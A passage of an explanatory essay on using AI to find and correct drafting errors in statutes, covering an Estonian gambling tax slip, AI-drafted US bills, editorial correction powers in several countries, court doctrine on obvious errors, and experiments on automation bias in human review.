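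Parliament could also have tried to backdate the correction to 1 January. It had recently backdated another tax change. KPMG's *Estonia* (2025) reports that amendments to the motor vehicle tax, adopted in late 2025, were to apply from 1 January of that year. Those amendments included relief for families with children and for owners of minibuses, whereas backdating the gambling correction would have charged operators for January, when the law set no rate for their games. Tein had defended the short notice by arguing that nobody had a legitimate expectation of keeping the benefit of a mistake, and that argument would have supported backdating almost as well. But Tein stressed that the correction would apply only to the future, and parliament left it that way.

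The Riigikogu passed the correcting act less than four weeks after Tein introduced it. The act removes the word *osavusmängu* from item 7 of § 6 of the Gambling Tax Act. The error came from § 3 of the December act, whose wording became part of the Gambling Tax Act on 1 January. Amending § 3 in February might therefore have left the Gambling Tax Act unchanged, so an AI system that traced the error to § 3 and proposed a repair there would have been right in December but wrong in February. The correction will apply only until 1 January 2027, when the December act replaces the whole rate clause with one that never contained the word.

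### The steps of a correction

A drafter must first establish what the legislature meant. For the gambling tax, most of the records agreed. The Riigikogu's memorandum to the original bill describes a lower rate for games of chance and games of skill offered as remote gambling. The 2024 text of the tax law already covered both. According to the minutes of the Riigikogu's social affairs committee, the aim was to cut the rate by half a percentage point at a time until it reached 4% in 2029, which fits a rate of 5.5% for 2026.

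However, the first draft of the bill, which members introduced in the Riigikogu, already contained the surplus word. A program that compared the enacted clause with that draft would have found no difference and might have classified the word as deliberate.

An instruction to restore the previous version would also have been risky, because it is unclear which version that means. The committee minutes put the rate at 6% from 2024, with a rise to 7% planned for 2026, and some members wanted 7%. The day after parliament passed the correction, the Isamaa fraktsioon (2026), the parliamentary group of Kokk's party, introduced a bill to set a 7% rate from 2027. Its memorandum, *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus eelnõu seletuskiri* (2026), says that the error arose "allegedly" by mistake. Raising the rate to 7% would have been a new policy, whereas deleting the word kept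 the 5.5% that members had voted for in December.

After choosing the words, the drafter checks every reference and definition that the change affects. A reference that still works but has become too narrow is much harder to notice than one that points to a provision that doesn't exist. For example, the original gambling bill added a new kind of small lottery to a numbered list in the Gambling Act. Another paragraph referred only to items "3 and 4" of that list to say which games fall under a special contract-law rule on gambling debts. Both items still existed, but the rule would not have covered the new lottery. The finance committee fixed this in its list of changes for the Riigikogu's second reading by adding the new item to the reference.

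A correction can also break references that were correct. Suppose a drafter had corrected the gambling tax provision by splitting item 5 into separate items for games of chance and games of skill, and had renumbered the rest. In the Riigikogu's *Gambling Tax Act*, the rules on filing a return when there are no takings and on dividing surplus revenue both refer to items "4–9". The last kind of tournament would have moved from item 9 to item 10, and neither rule would have covered it.

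Definitions may be in another law. The tax act takes its definitions of gambling from the Gambling Act. According to the English text in Riigi Teataja, Estonia's State Gazette, the Gambling Act exempts some games of skill from its requirements, depending on what a player can win. A drafter who has only the tax act cannot tell exactly what "game of skill" covers.

The last step is to compare the old text with the new. A program can show that only one word has changed, but working out the tax on a few example games under both versions shows more about the effect. Online roulette should go from no rate to 5.5%, and the tax on online skill games, betting and lotteries should stay the same. The broad "remote gambling" wording gives the right result for roulette and skill games but the wrong one for betting and lotteries, so a drafter who tested it only on casinos would have approved it.

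| Step | What software can check | What needs a judgment of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the intended meaning | Where drafts, memoranda and minutes differ | Which record to believe |
| Choose the words | Whether they match parallel clauses | Whether those clauses express the same policy |
| Follow references and definitions | Whether each reference leads somewhere | Whether a working reference should now cover more or less |
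| Set the start date | Whether it meets the notice rules and begins a tax period | Whether to shorten the notice or backdate |
| Compare old and new text | Which words changed, and how test cases come out | Which cases to test, and what each result should be |

An AI system can attempt the judgments in the right-hand column too. A language model that had read the Estonian memoranda would very likely have concluded that parliament wanted to tax casinos. But no mechanical check can confirm such a conclusion, so someone has to review it or trust it. Who may then put the new words into the law is a separate legal question.

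### AI-written drafts in the US House and in Jersey

The most recent evidence on AI-written legal text comes from the US House of Representatives, where legislative counsel have been repairing bills that others drafted with chatbots. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that Politico's Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials about this in 2026. Some drafts come from members' staff and others from outside groups that want a law passed.

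Some of the mistakes Politico reported are harder to catch than others. A rule check would catch a bad citation but not a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, one of the faults Engadget relays. That definition is clear, but it leaves out the District of Columbia and tribal nations, which the sponsor may well have wanted to include. Politico also reported drafts that confused tax credits with tax deductions. A deduction reduces taxable income, while a credit reduces the tax itself. For someone who pays 22% on the last part of their income, a $1,000 deduction saves $220 and a $1,000 credit saves up to $1,000. Both words are correct tax terms, so a reviewer has to know what the sponsor intended to tell which is right.

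The reporting does not show how often AI drafts go wrong. Counsel remember the drafts that took up their time, and they may not realise that AI wrote a good one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House rules allow staff to write legislative materials with AI and that each office sets its own policy. In the case it describes, other people learned of the AI use because an aide to a member named Luna had left Claude's name on the work.

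The office's growing workload is also weak evidence about AI. According to Gizmodo, Warren Burke, who heads the office, told the House in 2025 that requests for legislation were up 72% from two years earlier. The comparison is fair because 2023 and 2025 were each the first year of a two-year Congress. But the figure counts all requests, and AI may explain only part of the rise.

The Legislative Drafting Office in Jersey, a Channel Island, had ChatGPT draft a law on commercial baking in 2023 and again in May 2024, the second time using both the free version and the newer GPT-4o. The office found ChatGPT good at suggesting provisions a drafter might not have thought of, but judged the provisions themselves "nowhere near rigorous enough for workable legislation". It also reports that language models often struggle to apply definitions and follow cross-references when answering questions about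 legislation. Correcting a statute requires both skills. The office now favours a hybrid in which a language model and a rule-based logic system support each other.

The baking trials tested the drafting of a whole new law, which requires inventing its structure and settling dozens of policy questions. A correction such as deleting one word from a tax clause requires much less invention but a closer reading of the surrounding law, so a model that drafts poorly could still be good at correcting errors.

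In a test also published in the December 2025 issue of *The Loophole*, Roy Lee rated how well several AI systems identified the detailed policy questions that need answers before drafting begins. The editor's summary presents this as a way to help drafters ask policy officials the right questions. AI could help with corrections in the same way. For the Estonian clause, it could draft questions for the people who know the answers, such as whether parliament meant to tax both kinds of game and from what date.

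### Silent errors

Some AI mistakes read well and run without error messages but mean something different from what the author wanted, like those in the Prolog translation of the US home-sale exemption. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) calls these silent errors and describes three in detail.

Wiles asked the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to translate four English rules into Wolfram Language code. All four translations ran, and Wiles accepted them at the time, but later, while preparing the paper published in August 2026, discovered that three of them stated the wrong rule.

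Under one rule, people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. The code's result was that everyone had to leave. This was correct for three of the four test cases ChatGPT had written. It was wrong for the fourth, Alice, who wore a tie and was not blond, but neither ChatGPT nor Wiles noticed.

Another rule required a manager's secretary to write down anything the manager was obliged to do. In its notes on one test, ChatGPT correctly predicted no obligation, because Dave, the person in the example, was not a manager. The code imposed the obligation anyway, because it never checked who was a manager. Wiles had already been through three rounds of correction with ChatGPT on this rule. The last faulty translation was of a rule meant to keep satellites more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface,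 so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away.

This was a small, exploratory study of one old model, with one session, no repeated trials and Wiles as the only judge, so three failures out of four does not show how often the models of late 2026 would fail. Wiles expects newer models to translate better, but argues that this does not make an unchecked translation trustworthy. The study is more informative about review, because a motivated author read the code, ran it and saw the wrong answers on the screen, and still accepted them. Wiles recommends that AI systems propose translations and that people verify them with test cases, but warns that people have to check the test cases too.

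The rules in the study became code, which a tester can at least check by running an example. A silent error in a statute may go unnoticed until somebody applies the clause to a real case. Wiles mentions a dispute over overtime pay in Maine that a court decided in 2017 based on a missing comma. The law denied overtime for a list of activities that ended with "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain goods. A dairy's drivers distributed goods but did not pack them. Without a comma before "or", the court read the phrase as covering only packing, and the dairy later settled with the drivers for $5 million. An AI system that added the comma to tidy the punctuation would have made the sentence look more correct but taken away the drivers' claim to overtime.

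## Who has the legal power to change a statute's text

An AI system can draft a correction to a statute but has no legal power to put it into the text. There are four legal ways to correct a statute. Legislators can amend the bill before they pass it. Afterwards, the legislature can pass a correcting act, the office that publishes the law can make an editorial change, or a court can read the text as if it contained the right words. Regulations are easier to correct because the agency that made them can usually amend them. The US health department did this with wrong citations that AI had helped it find.

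### Amendments before the vote

Before the vote, almost anybody, or an AI system, may draft the correction, since members decide whether it goes into the bill.

This freedom ends with the vote, even for the clerks who prepare the official copy. In 2005 the US Senate passed a budget bill with a 13-month limit on Medicare payments for renting certain medical equipment. A clerk who prepared the copy for the House of Representatives wrote 36 months by mistake, and the House passed that version. Before the president signed the bill, a clerk changed the figure back to 13. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same text, and the advocacy group Public Citizen sued. It lost in a federal appeals court in 2007 because US courts accept a bill as authentic once the presiding officers of both chambers have signed it. An AI system would also have no authority to "tidy" a bill after the vote,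 but an American court might well refuse to examine the change.

### Editorial powers in Australia, New Zealand and the United States

In Australia, the First Parliamentary Counsel heads the office that drafts federal bills and may also make editorial changes when the office prepares a consolidated text. The *Legislation Act 2003*, in the 2019 version now in force, lists many permitted changes, including changes to spelling, punctuation, numbering, cross-references and the choice between "and" and "or", and corrections of mistakes in amending acts. With one exception for transitional and similar provisions, counsel may not make any change "that would change the effect of the Act or instrument". According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Editorial changes reports* page, counsel also cannot use the power to resolve an ambiguity or rewrite legislation.

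In Australia, an editorial change has the same force as an amendment that took effect on the day the office registered the new text. Courts also presume that the authorised version is correct "unless the contrary is proved". So if an AI system made a bad edit and nobody noticed, people would have to treat the edited text as the law until somebody proved it wrong.

New Zealand's test is almost the same. Section 86 of the *Legislation Act 2019* rules out any change that, "if enacted, would change the effect of the provision". The official must therefore ask whether the provision would work differently if parliament had passed the change as an ordinary amendment. The *Legislation Amendment Act 2026* lengthened the list of permitted changes, for instance by letting editors omit spent provisions, but did not change this test. In April, editors put exact dates into the 2026 act's own commencement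 section under a rule that lets them replace formulas such as "6 months after Royal assent".

American states often give similar powers to an official called a revisor of statutes. Section 3C.10 of Minnesota's statutes allows the revisor to correct misspelled words and manifest clerical errors, but not to alter the "sense, meaning, or effect" of any act.

The federal government is stricter. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, part of the House of Representatives, publishes the US Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject in volumes called titles. Congress has enacted some titles as law, and in those the office reproduces Congress's mistakes and adds a footnote such as "So in original". The other titles are only evidence of the law, and the original acts prevail if the wording differs. The office drafts corrected versions of whole titles, but Congress has to enact them, and Ho and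 colleagues report that each title takes several years.

| Place | Who makes editorial changes | Limit | What the edited text is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | First Parliamentary Counsel | No change of effect, with one exception for transitional and similar provisions | Same force as an amendment |
| New Zealand | Parliamentary Counsel Office, and agencies it authorises for their own rules | No change that would alter a provision's effect if enacted | The official version of the law |
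| Minnesota | Revisor of statutes | No change of sense, meaning or effect | The state's published statutes |
| US Code | Office of the Law Revision Counsel | No correction of enacted wording without Congress | Law in some titles, only evidence of it in others |

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel publishes a running record of editorial changes to statutes and other legislation. *Editorial Changes* (2026) lists changes to 27 consolidated texts between 1 July and 22 August. It has 56 entries, though some edits appear under two headings. Of these entries, 29 are for edits that gave effect to an amendment that misdescribed the text it was meant to change. One amendment did not name the document it amended. Another referred to the "Office Holders" determination instead of the "Office Holder" determination.

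All the entries from late July and August concern rules and other instruments made under acts, rather than acts themselves. There is roughly one change a day, so lawyers can decide each one without AI. They might not be able to if AI searched the whole statute book and found hundreds of old errors at once.

### Applying the test to three errors

The editorial test is harder to apply than it looks, because a drafting error often affects what the law does. One of the New Zealand Parliament's worked examples in section 87 is an act that repeals section 85(3) of another act, which has no section 85. The context makes it obvious that the drafter meant section 75(3), so an editor may correct the number. Read literally, the uncorrected repeal does nothing, so the correction removes a rule. The example makes sense only if the "effect" of a provision is what the legislature obviously meant it to do.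 An editor therefore has to judge intent even to correct a wrong number.

Most misspellings pass the test easily. If a statute taxes "roulete", adding the missing letter doesn't change the law's effect. But a spelling mistake can produce another real word. If a clause provides that an operator "shall now be liable" and the drafter may have meant "not", changing one letter reverses the rule, and a spelling checker won't flag either version.

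A broken cross-reference qualifies for editorial correction if it leads nowhere and only one correction makes sense. If it could plausibly refer to either of two sections, choosing one would resolve an ambiguity, which the Australian office does not allow. Correcting a reference that works but covers too little is riskier still. The Estonian committee edited only a number when it added the new small lottery to the rule on gambling debts, but this changed which debts the rule covered.

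Deleting the surplus word from Estonia's gambling tax fails the test, because it made casinos liable for tax. The Estonian authorities did not treat the tax on casinos as having existed all along, although a lawyer for the state could have argued that the deletion changed nothing because everybody knew what parliament meant. The casinos' payments for January and February were voluntary, and parliament passed an act to restore the tax. Estonia's constitution also requires a law to set state taxes.

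The Estonian gazette could correct the auditing law without a vote because its own editors, and not parliament, had made that mistake.

Governments cannot make automated editing safe just by limiting it to certain types of edit, because an AI system that could change only punctuation and conjunctions could still take away people's rights. The Australian and New Zealand lists both include punctuation and the choice between "and" and "or", yet a comma would have defeated the Maine drivers' overtime claim, and one "and" would have kept a choir from getting a culture grant.

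### Whether an official may leave the decision to software

Australian law seems to require a human decision, because the First Parliamentary Counsel may make an editorial change only if "he or she considers" it desirable for one of the permitted reasons. Software can suggest a change, but counsel probably has to see it to consider it desirable.

An Australian tax case supports the same conclusion. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on a tax debt. The majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. One judge dissented, warning that this view of decisions would not suit a government that increasingly relies on automation. Parliament can remove the difficulty by legislation. The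 Migration Act 1958, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, but Australia's provisions on editorial changes contain nothing similar.

In New Zealand, who can change a statute's text depends partly on who can receive a delegated power. The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee advises that delegating a statutory power requires an express provision, and that some powers, such as making subsidiary legislation, are too important to delegate. Parliament allowed the Chief Parliamentary Counsel to delegate powers to "any employee" of the office, and in 2026 it added contractors and people on secondment, but none of these categories includes a computer program.

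But the 2026 act also introduced something closer to approving a system. Many New Zealand agencies publish their own rules, and about 120 agencies administer such rules, according to the Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Legislation Amendment Bill* (2025), a disclosure statement about the reform. The Chief Parliamentary Counsel can now authorise an agency to make editorial changes to the rules it publishes, after considering whether the agency's processes give "reasonable assurance" that it will use the power properly. The authorisation can cover only certain kinds of change.

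An agency could presumably include an AI checker in those processes, and the Chief Parliamentary Counsel would then judge the process rather than each edit. The agency would still exercise the power and would have to publish a general outline of its changes. It is unclear whether it could let the AI make changes that none of its staff had read. The scheme does not cover acts of parliament.

It is also unclear how much attention a human decision requires. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 editorial changes and counsel approves the list after reading ten. A court might doubt that counsel considered each of the other 190. A government that wanted fully autonomous editorial changes would do better to authorize them by statute than to rely on counsel's approval of a list.

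### How courts correct obvious errors

A court can decide a case as if a statute's text were correct, but it cannot change the text itself. The leading English example is *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The Arbitration Act 1996 had reworded an older rule on appeals. Read literally, the new wording stopped people from appealing against a High Court decision on whether to halt a lawsuit so that the dispute could go to arbitration. Nothing suggested that Parliament had wanted to abolish this right of appeal through an amendment meant only to bring the older rule into line with the new Act. The Lords read extra words into the rule so that it restricted appeals only from decisions under sections that themselves provide for an appeal.

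Lord Nicholls set out what a court must be "abundantly sure" of before it does this:

1. the purpose of the provision;
2. that the drafter and Parliament failed to carry out that purpose by inadvertence;
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted if it had noticed the error, though not necessarily the exact words.

Even then, a court may refuse if the change is too far-reaching or the subject, such as criminal law, calls for a strict reading.

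An AI system could do much of the research for the first condition by comparing a bill's drafts, memoranda and minutes.

It is harder to establish from documents that an error was inadvertent. For the Estonian clause, an AI system could have pointed to the three parallel clauses that lack the extra word, but it could not have questioned the officials and members who disagreed about how the word got in.

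The third condition is easier for a court to meet than for an AI editor. A judge who was sure that parliament meant to tax both kinds of game at 5.5% would not have had to choose between deleting a word and adding several. An editor has to choose the exact words, which will also apply to cases nobody has thought of yet.

"Abundantly sure" is a much higher standard than most automated checks could meet. A tool whose flags are right 75% of the time can only give a court something to investigate. Judges also hear from both sides before they decide. In Estonia, a casino's lawyers would have argued for the literal text, but an AI system can edit a clause without anyone having to argue against the change.

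American courts are wary of correcting obvious drafting slips, which they call scrivener's errors. The Supreme Court corrected one in *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993). In 1916 Congress had allowed national banks in small towns to sell insurance, but misplaced quotation marks made the new rule look like part of an older section. Congress replaced that section in 1918 without repeating the rule, so on a literal reading it had repealed the rule. The editors of the US Code accepted that reading and left the rule out from 1952. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the punctuation was a mistake and that the rule had been in force all along. The editors had been wrong about what Congress had done for some forty years, and banks kept their power to sell insurance only because the editors could not change the law.

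The Supreme Court declined to supply missing words in *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004). The bankruptcy statute had listed the people a court could pay from a bankrupt's estate, ending with "or to the debtor's attorney". A 1994 amendment dropped those words, which left the list with no "or" before its last item, while a later line still mentioned an attorney. The omission looked very much like a mistake, but the Court applied the text as it stood and said that Congress should amend it if it had meant something else.

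The Estonian clause might have met all three of Lord Nicholls's conditions, but a court would still have hesitated to impose a tax that the text did not contain. If the state had won such a case, it would have collected more tax than under the correcting act. A court declares what the law has meant from the start, so the casinos would have owed tax for January and February too.

### Correcting acts and the retail glitch

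Errors that are too consequential for an editor to correct and too doubtful for a court to correct have to go back to the legislature. This is the only route where the constitution alone limits the substance of the change, but it can be very slow.

Ho and colleagues give the example of the "retail glitch" in the US tax act of December 2017. Congress meant to let businesses write off the cost of certain improvements to building interiors, such as a shop refit, over 15 years. The act left out a cross-reference, so the cost fell under the general 39-year period for commercial buildings. The mistake also excluded these improvements from a temporary rule that let businesses deduct the whole cost of shorter-lived property at once.

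A shop that spent $390,000 on a refit could deduct about $10,000 a year over 39 years. Over 15 years it could have deducted $26,000 a year, and under the temporary rule it could have deducted all $390,000 in the first year. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, the error reduced the first year's tax saving from $81,900 to about $2,100.

People noticed the omission within months, and hardly anyone disputed what Congress had meant, but the tax authorities applied the law as written. An editor with Australian powers could not have restored the cross-reference. Those powers cover cross-referencing errors, but this correction would plainly have changed the effect of the act. A correcting act needed votes from Democrats, none of whom had voted for the original act and who controlled the House from January 2019. Congress restored the cross-reference in March 2020, in its first large coronavirus relief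 package.

The correction applied retroactively, so businesses could claim the deductions for 2018 and 2019. Backdating it was easier than backdating Estonia's would have been, because this correction gave taxpayers money instead of charging them. Even so, a shop that needed the cash in 2018 waited more than two years for it. AI could have found the missing reference before the vote, when members could have added it quickly. AI could also have drafted the correction quickly after the vote, but that would not have removed the delay in Congress.

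In New Zealand, the Chief Parliamentary Counsel prepares "revision bills" that restate old acts in modern form. Since the 2026 reform, these bills may also change the law's effect to clarify Parliament's intent, resolve ambiguities or reconcile inconsistencies. The bill's explanatory note must point out the changes that the Counsel considers to need particular attention. Parliament also made clear that its members may amend a revision bill for any purpose before passing it.

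### The Sludge Unit proposal

Ho and colleagues propose a faster procedure for the US Congress. Independent expert commissions called Sludge Units, none of which exists yet, would search parts of the US Code for obsolete provisions. Each unit would put its proposed repeals and revisions into one package, which Congress would accept or reject in a single vote without amendments.

The model is the commission that Congress created to close military bases. Every base had a defender in Congress, so members found it hard to close them one at a time. With a single list, members had to weigh the benefit of all the closures against the loss of one base, and they could blame the commission for that loss. Ho and colleagues think that obsolete provisions survive for a similar reason, since legislators gain little from repealing them and somebody may benefit from each one. Their example is an annual report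 on the presidential $1 coin. The Federal Reserve has recommended for over a decade that Congress abolish the report, and the coin programme ended in 2016.

Under the base-closure law of 1990, the commission's list took effect unless Congress voted to block it. Each Sludge Unit package, however, would change statutes, so Congress would have to pass it as an act. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the president's power to cancel individual spending items and held that even a partial repeal of a statute has to pass both chambers and go to the president.

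If Congress passed the package, every change in it would have the force of law, including substantive changes and any that an AI system wrote and no lawyer read. Nobody could later object that whoever wrote a change lacked the power to make it. But the vote would cover only the wording in the package, and would not authorise the unit or its software to correct a mistake discovered the next day.

The ban on amendments makes such mistakes harder to fix. Suppose a package contains 500 changes, each with a 1% chance of having an unintended effect. About five would have one, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A member who spotted a mistake could not strike it out, and would have to accept it or vote against all 500 changes. San Francisco's legislators, by contrast, could amend the AI-assisted ordinance on reporting requirements, and they had a number of reports restored before passing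 it.

Several of those legislators also objected that the ordinance was too large to review, and one admitted using AI to understand it before voting. Ho and colleagues reply that lawyers and city departments had already examined each provision, and that correcting a code piece by piece hardly works. San Francisco's 2023 ordinance to reduce reporting, for example, abolished two requirements and created a new one. If a Sludge Unit skipped the examination of each provision, the first reply would no longer hold, and legislators would be voting on a package that no one had read in full.

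The units would not help much with errors like the retail glitch either. Ho and colleagues limit them to provisions that are obsolete or no longer serve their purpose, regardless of the merits of the underlying policy, because this keeps the packages uncontroversial. A missing cross-reference in a new tax act is not old, and it becomes controversial once billions of dollars depend on it. Congress could widen the mandate to include such errors, but members would then have more reasons to vote against the package.

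## What a lawyer's review of each change catches and misses

In semi-autonomous correction, a lawyer's review is meant to stop wrong changes before they reach the law. There seems to be no published experiment on lawyers reviewing AI corrections to statutes. Experiments on similar work suggest that reviewers catch most mistakes that are visible on the page, but far fewer of those that can be spotted only by someone who understands the rules.

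### Reviewing one change

Suppose an AI system had proposed deleting the surplus word from the Estonian gambling bill. A lawyer would first check that the system had used the current version of the bill and quoted it correctly. The lawyer would then repeat the drafter's checks on parliament's intent, the related provisions and a few example cases before accepting, editing or rejecting the change.

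Lawyers edit a change when the AI has found a real error but worded the correction badly. Wrongly rejecting a change also does harm, because it leaves the original error in the law.

To do this in a few minutes, the lawyer needs to see the old and new wording side by side, the date of the version the AI read, the passages on which it based its view of the intent, and every provision that refers to the changed words. Without these, the lawyer has to repeat the AI's research or trust it.

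A tool for the Los Angeles courts already presents some of this information. When a company that buys old debts sues a debtor who doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check its papers against California's statutory requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Default Assistant" that recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied. It extracts quotations from the papers, discards any it can't find in the original document, and only then writes its recommendation, which the reviewer can check against the quotations highlighted in the original. This process guards against invented quotations, but it can still miss relevant text. When the task is correcting a statute, the missed text is often what matters, such as a definition in another act.

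Showing reviewers the AI's conclusion can make them less accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and varied what an AI assistant showed them. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but made workers less accurate than those without help when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. In a later round with more practised workers, the quotations no longer helped, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy.

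A correction tool could show the lawyer the flagged clause with the related provisions and ask what is wrong, if anything, before presenting its proposal for approval. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The extra step would take time on every change, including the many sound ones.

### Experiments on people who check AI suggestions

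Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Worledge and colleagues looked for it in 66 law students. They trained the students for 80 minutes, then gave each of them 12 default judgment cases. Some students, chosen at random, also received recommendations from a tool called the Default Assistant. These students judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time. They followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

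Much of the gain in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer sound cases, since most of the papers were in order. Students with the tool did not find more defects of every kind. Where companies had asked for more than they had originally claimed, students with the tool caught 17 of 18 defects and those without it caught 11. But when the defect was in the debtor's address, students with the tool caught 12 of 19 and those without it caught 13. Each group found only three of the six gaps in the record of who had owned the debt. These numbers are small, but finding defects is the ability that matters most in reviewing corrections.

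In an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025), how often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Each percentage comes from only a few tables, some of which may have been unusually hard. Still, most of the expensive errors in statutes are clauses that are well formed but wrong, and these are most like the errors that required an understanding of the rules.

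Beck and colleagues also found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. An office that makes lawyers write replacement wording for every change they reject may likewise get fewer rejections. In the same study, a small bonus for the most accurate workers had no effect, and workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

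Professionals, too, can be influenced by an error they have the information to correct, whether or not they think an AI made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which answers were correct. The right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. When the mark shown was too low, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points off if they thought a colleague had given it, and 22% further off if they thought an AI had. When the mark shown was too high, the label made no significant difference, but teachers were still almost two points off.

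The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

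Other research is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. After adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and similar studies that did find the bias found it was much weaker.

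Legislative counsel are experts doing their own work, so they would probably do better than online workers. But after approving several hundred good corrections in a row, counsel would have more reason to trust the tool than the radiologists had after ten.

### Time pressure, volume and loss of skill

The Los Angeles court's review missed serious defects under a heavy workload. The court sends up to 30,000 debt collection requests a year to its staff, who spend an average of four minutes on a case with about 55 pages of documents and over a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 cases in which a company had requested a default judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests, although six had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

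The students did much better. In the cases they saw, those without AI caught 8 of 11 such defects and those with AI caught 9. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, which may have helped them more than the AI did. A drafting office whose AI system produces corrections faster than its lawyers can read them would be in the same position as the court.

Time pressure can make a reviewer's mistakes larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a mistake of their own. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate, but it made the errors larger. An office that only counted its mistakes would miss this effect, which matters in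 legislation because a few large errors can do more harm than many small ones.

The risk of being sanctioned for AI errors does not ensure that lawyers check properly. Scientific American reported in 2026 that researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,400 cases in which courts had dealt with such errors, though some involved people without lawyers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers rarely know where a given tool tends to fail, so they can't tell which parts of its output need the most attention. They may formally meet a duty to review without the review having much effect.

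Lawyers might also lose the skill to spot errors if AI does most of the checking. There is little evidence on this in law, and some of it suggests the opposite. In a trial of about 100 law students, reported in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI to summarise legal materials did better than the rest on a later task without AI. However, the trial covered only one sequence of tasks, whereas legislative counsel might rely on a tool for years.

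When all the students in the same trial used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. A statute that counsel drafted carefully is more like a strong memo, so an office should check whether the AI's edits improve sound provisions or merely change them.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

If people are poor at checking algorithms, requiring them to check may do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, but a government can avoid that restriction by adding a token human signature. Others relied on officials' discretion or called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argued that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people tend to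 follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this.

Green's larger worry was that such rules may lead officials and the public to accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject, because they believe a person will catch its mistakes. The algorithm's makers can then blame that person when something goes wrong. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, provided they kept their discretion. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy, and Green argued that a judge's discretion does not make it more accurate.

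Some later evidence supports Green. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) replies that results are mixed and that researchers should look for the conditions under which oversight works. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, found no sign that judges rely on the scores too heavily, and a field trial with 1,891 participants found no effect on the main outcomes. This answers the concern about blind deference but not the rest of Green's case, since judges who ignore a tool aren't necessarily correcting its mistakes. Green cites evidence that American judges who depart from risk scores mostly do so to detain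 more people.

Statutory correction is a better setting for review than most of Green's examples, because a lawyer can compare a proposed clause with the bill, the memorandum and the related provisions, whereas nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. The law students' results also show that people can do better with a tool than without one. On six of the seven requirements, students using the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance.

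Green's warning about false security still applies. A parliament might adopt a poor correction tool because a lawyer will approve each change, without asking how many wrong changes the lawyer will notice. Green proposed that before agencies use an algorithm, they publish evidence that their form of oversight works and obtain public approval.

A drafting office could get such evidence by planting known errors among the proposed changes and counting how many its lawyers caught. It would need to count across many changes, because a single decision rarely reveals whether a reviewer was biased, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes about legal disputes. If lawyers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 56% and 81%. The office would have to remove all the planted errors afterwards.

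### Reviewing 1,000 changes

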